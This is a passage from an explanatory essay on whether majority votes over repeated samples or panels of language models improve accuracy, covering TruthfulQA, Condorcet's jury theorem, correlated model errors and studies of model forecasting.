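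Next-token training can explain why larger models were less truthful. A larger model predicts text more accurately, so where people often repeat a misconception, it is more likely to predict that misconception. Lin and colleagues therefore suggested that, to make models truthful, training them to do something other than imitate web text was more promising than enlarging them.

Lin and colleagues chose questions that mislead people, so we can't use their results to estimate how often the most common answer is wrong in general. The results do show that a model's answers can get worse as it summarizes its corpus better.

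Models have improved since 2021, probably in large part because of post-training, but their later scores are hard to interpret because many researchers used a flawed multiple-choice version of the test. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a decision tree, a short series of simple checks, could in theory pick the right option 79.6 percent of the time without seeing the question.

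Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, in which a model chooses between a true answer and a popular falsehood. The two answers are similar in length and format where possible. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) probably came close to human performance, though the researchers had no human score for this version. The other models did less well.

Even in the new version, a simple statistical model can tell the true answers from the false ones, again without seeing the question, according to *Judging by the cover*. It uses six features of the answers' wording, including length, hedging and negation. These flaws affect only the multiple-choice scores, since the 2021 figures of 58 and 94 percent are for answers that the models and people wrote themselves.

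In a newer test, described in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), researchers kept the correct answer to each multiple-choice question the same and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by views of their Wikipedia pages. Accuracy changed greatly with the wrong options and was lower when they were more popular. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, the most famous wrong option, over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

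Page views measure how familiar a name is, not how many people would give it as the answer to the question. A model that favours famous names can therefore choose a wrong answer that hardly any author gave, and a real vote among authors might have avoided the mistake.

### Asking one model many times

If a single output is unreliable, we could ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer. The jury theorem seems to fit this procedure. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that when the model, prompt and settings stay the same and each answer is a separate random draw, the answers are independent and each has the same probability of being right. If the question has two possible answers and every draw counts once, the theorem's only requirement still in doubt is that each answer has more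 than a one-half chance of being right.

That requirement determines whether the majority converges on the right answer, because the majority converges on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose that out of every ten yes-or-no questions, a model answers six correctly 70 percent of the time and the other four correctly 30 percent of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

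| Number of samples | Six questions in ten | Other four | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 56% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 58% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 60% |

Accuracy with 25 samples is just under 60 percent, and more samples cannot raise it above 60. As in the competence-sensitive theorem, the ceiling is the share of cases that favour the truth. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average of 54 percent would miss this ceiling. If the model were instead right 70 percent of the time on only four questions in ten, polling would lower its accuracy from 46 percent towards 40.

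As with the electorate that split 60 to 40, you can't tell from the votes which questions the majority gets wrong. A poll with many votes here splits about 70 to 30 on every question, whether the 70 percent are right or wrong.

Average competence can be misleading even when competence is above one half on every question. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions on which advisers have an average competence of 0.7. They poll fourteen advisers and settle ties by a coin toss. If competence is 0.7 on every question, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If it is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the rest, the majority is right only 76 percent of the time, because polling fourteen advisers improves accuracy only slightly on the harder half.

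Taking the majority answer from several samples of a model's output doesn't recover a vote among its authors either, because the samples reflect the authors' unequal weights. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 people knew the answer, but the 30 who were wrong posted ten times each, so the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.19. A majority of eleven samples from that model is right about 1 percent of the time.

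### What polling one model achieved

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this with five open, post-trained models. They asked yes-or-no or true-or-false questions from four sets and took 25 samples per question. BoolQ contains factual questions, and Com2Sense contains statements that test common sense. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and the forecasting questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. The expert set had 35 questions, and the others had 100 each.

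The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a temperature of 1, first for an average single sample and then for the majority.

| Model | Facts | Common sense | Expert | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 → 61 | not reported | 27 → 29 | 53 → 54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 10 → 12 | 50 → 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 12 → 9 | 49 → 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 28 → 25 | 50 → 50 |
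| Qwen3-235B | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 21 → 20 | 52 → 52 |

With so few questions, each majority score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and by more on the expert set. Most of the changes are too small to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B's gain of 6 points on facts may be real, but no model gained consistently.

The three large losses on common sense are weak evidence that voting does harm, because the paper does not explain them. Voting could have caused them only if, on the questions where a model's majority was wrong, about a third or more of its samples were still right on average. A difference in how the researchers collected or processed the two kinds of score could also have produced them.

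Every model did far worse than a coin toss on the expert questions, partly because Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly. The result still illustrates how a vote on such questions returns the same wrong answers with more apparent support.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested the "surprisingly popular" method, which is designed for cases where the majority is wrong. It asks each voter for an answer and a guess at how others will vote, then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80 percent say "yes" and expect 95 percent to agree, while the 20 percent who correctly say "no" expect 80 percent to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent, which leaves 8 percent for "no". Since 20 percent actually say "no", the method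 picks "no".

This works because the informed minority foresees the majority's mistake, but there was seldom such a minority among the models. On the pooled answers to the expert questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80 percent of the time. Reversing a simple majority vote would have worked about as well, because the models were so often wrong on those questions. On the other question sets, reversing the method's recommendation did no better than chance.

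Repeated sampling has a better record in mathematics, where researchers often have a model write out its reasoning from scratch several times and take the most common final answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute success in mathematics to programs that can check answers and discard wrong ones. But this can't explain why voting alone helps, because a plain vote doesn't involve checking answers.

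Their own figures suggest a simpler reason. Depending on the model, the most common of 200 answers was wrong on only 4 to 26 percent of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 4 to 76 percent of problems from the AIME, another mathematics competition. Voting can remove occasional slips when a model usually reaches the right answer. But when the most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, one error made up 65 to 87 percent of all the wrong answers, and drawing more samples could not correct it.

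### Asking several models

Models from different companies might make different mistakes. If so, a panel of them could correct errors that one model repeats every time. But the panel would be counting models' votes, so even if its models were perfectly independent, that would not show that the people who wrote their training text had judged anything independently.

In an early study, *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and smaller models to classify the tone of financial text. Taking a majority vote improved the results only marginally. They concluded that the models were not independent and, as a corollary, that a majority vote of dependent classifiers should not beat the best one.

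The corollary doesn't follow, because independence helps to guarantee a gain but isn't necessary for one. Sasahara and colleagues give a counterexample with three advisers. All three are right together 50 percent of the time, exactly two are right 30 percent of the time, and none is right the other 20 percent. Each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.52. Yet their majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the 78 percent for equally accurate independent advisers. A vote may also disappoint for other reasons, such as one model being much better than the rest. To show dependence, we need to compare the models' errors question by question.

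Kohli (2026) made that comparison in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two chatbot answers.

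On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for correlated voters gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. The last column of the table shows the panel's estimated accuracy if its members had erred independently, with some allowance for differences in item difficulty.

| Test | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single model | If errors were independent |
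|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model is a demanding standard because nobody can identify it without already having correct answers. By Kohli's figures, a model picked at random from the nine would have been right about 67.5 percent of the time on MNLI, and the vote did 4.5 points better. This result is consistent with the modest claim that many judges usually do better than one, but not with the promise of near certainty.

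Choosing models from different companies did little to help. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the number of effective votes on MNLI fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Having the models write out their reasoning first also lowered the number to 1.9. Weighting models by their accuracy, which requires known answers, improved the MNLI result by only 0.2 points.

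For three of the tests, however, the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. Some items are ambiguous, so a panel that disagrees with most of the annotators is not necessarily wrong. RewardBench's answers did not come from such a vote, but the models' errors were just as correlated there, so the human labels are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 9 percent of those. In a simulation by Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. If they err independently, all fourteen are wrong about once in twenty million questions. With the stronger of the simulation's two correlations, all fourteen are wrong about once in 66 questions, and the user sees only that they agree.

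Accurate, independent advisers often disagree. If twenty of them are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two dissent on about 61 percent of questions. A panel that disagrees much less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would may be making shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues propose this as a test for dependence, but they have not tried it on real models, and they caution that a mixture of easy and hard questions can also reduce disagreement.

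### Forecasts that improved

Some polls of models have improved accuracy. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve models for the probabilities of future events in a forecasting tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models' median forecasts were more accurate than always answering 50 percent, and their accuracy was not statistically different from that of the median forecasts of 925 people. In an earlier study, GPT-4 on its own had not significantly beaten the 50 percent rule. The comparison with people covered only 31 questions, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

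In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested fifteen newer models on 94 questions whose outcomes became known after all the models' training data ended. Douven graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The plain average of the fifteen forecasts scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50 percent only 51 percent of the time.

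Douven then used 160 earlier questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. On the 94 new questions, logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, scored 0.241 and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both did better than the plain average and each individual model. But the neural network did worse than always answering 50 percent, and logistic regression did only slightly better, so the gain came mostly from correcting poor forecasts.

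The weights are far from giving each model an equal vote. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while a model's own accuracy made little difference. If two models share a bias, subtracting one forecast from the other can cancel the bias and leave useful information.

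Douven found that a formula based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored 0.243. The formula can only produce probabilities between 27 and 73 percent, so some of its success probably came from avoiding confident mistakes.

Douven's gains were possible because the outcomes of 160 resolved questions showed which combinations of forecasts had worked, information that a plain vote doesn't use. The models in the 2024 tournament also had outside help, since every prompt included background on the question and some models could search the internet. Douven's prompt told the models not to search, so they had only their training. This difference may be why a simple median worked in the tournament and a simple average failed in Douven's study, though the models and questions differed too.

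Douven also compared the models with traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, who bet on the same kinds of question. Across 208 questions, the models' average forecast scored 0.266, where lower is better. The market's prices in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132, even though the models had an advantage on questions already settled by then. Douven attributes the market's lead to traders who know different things and respond to each other's bets. Sampling the same model again cannot add new information the way a new trader can.
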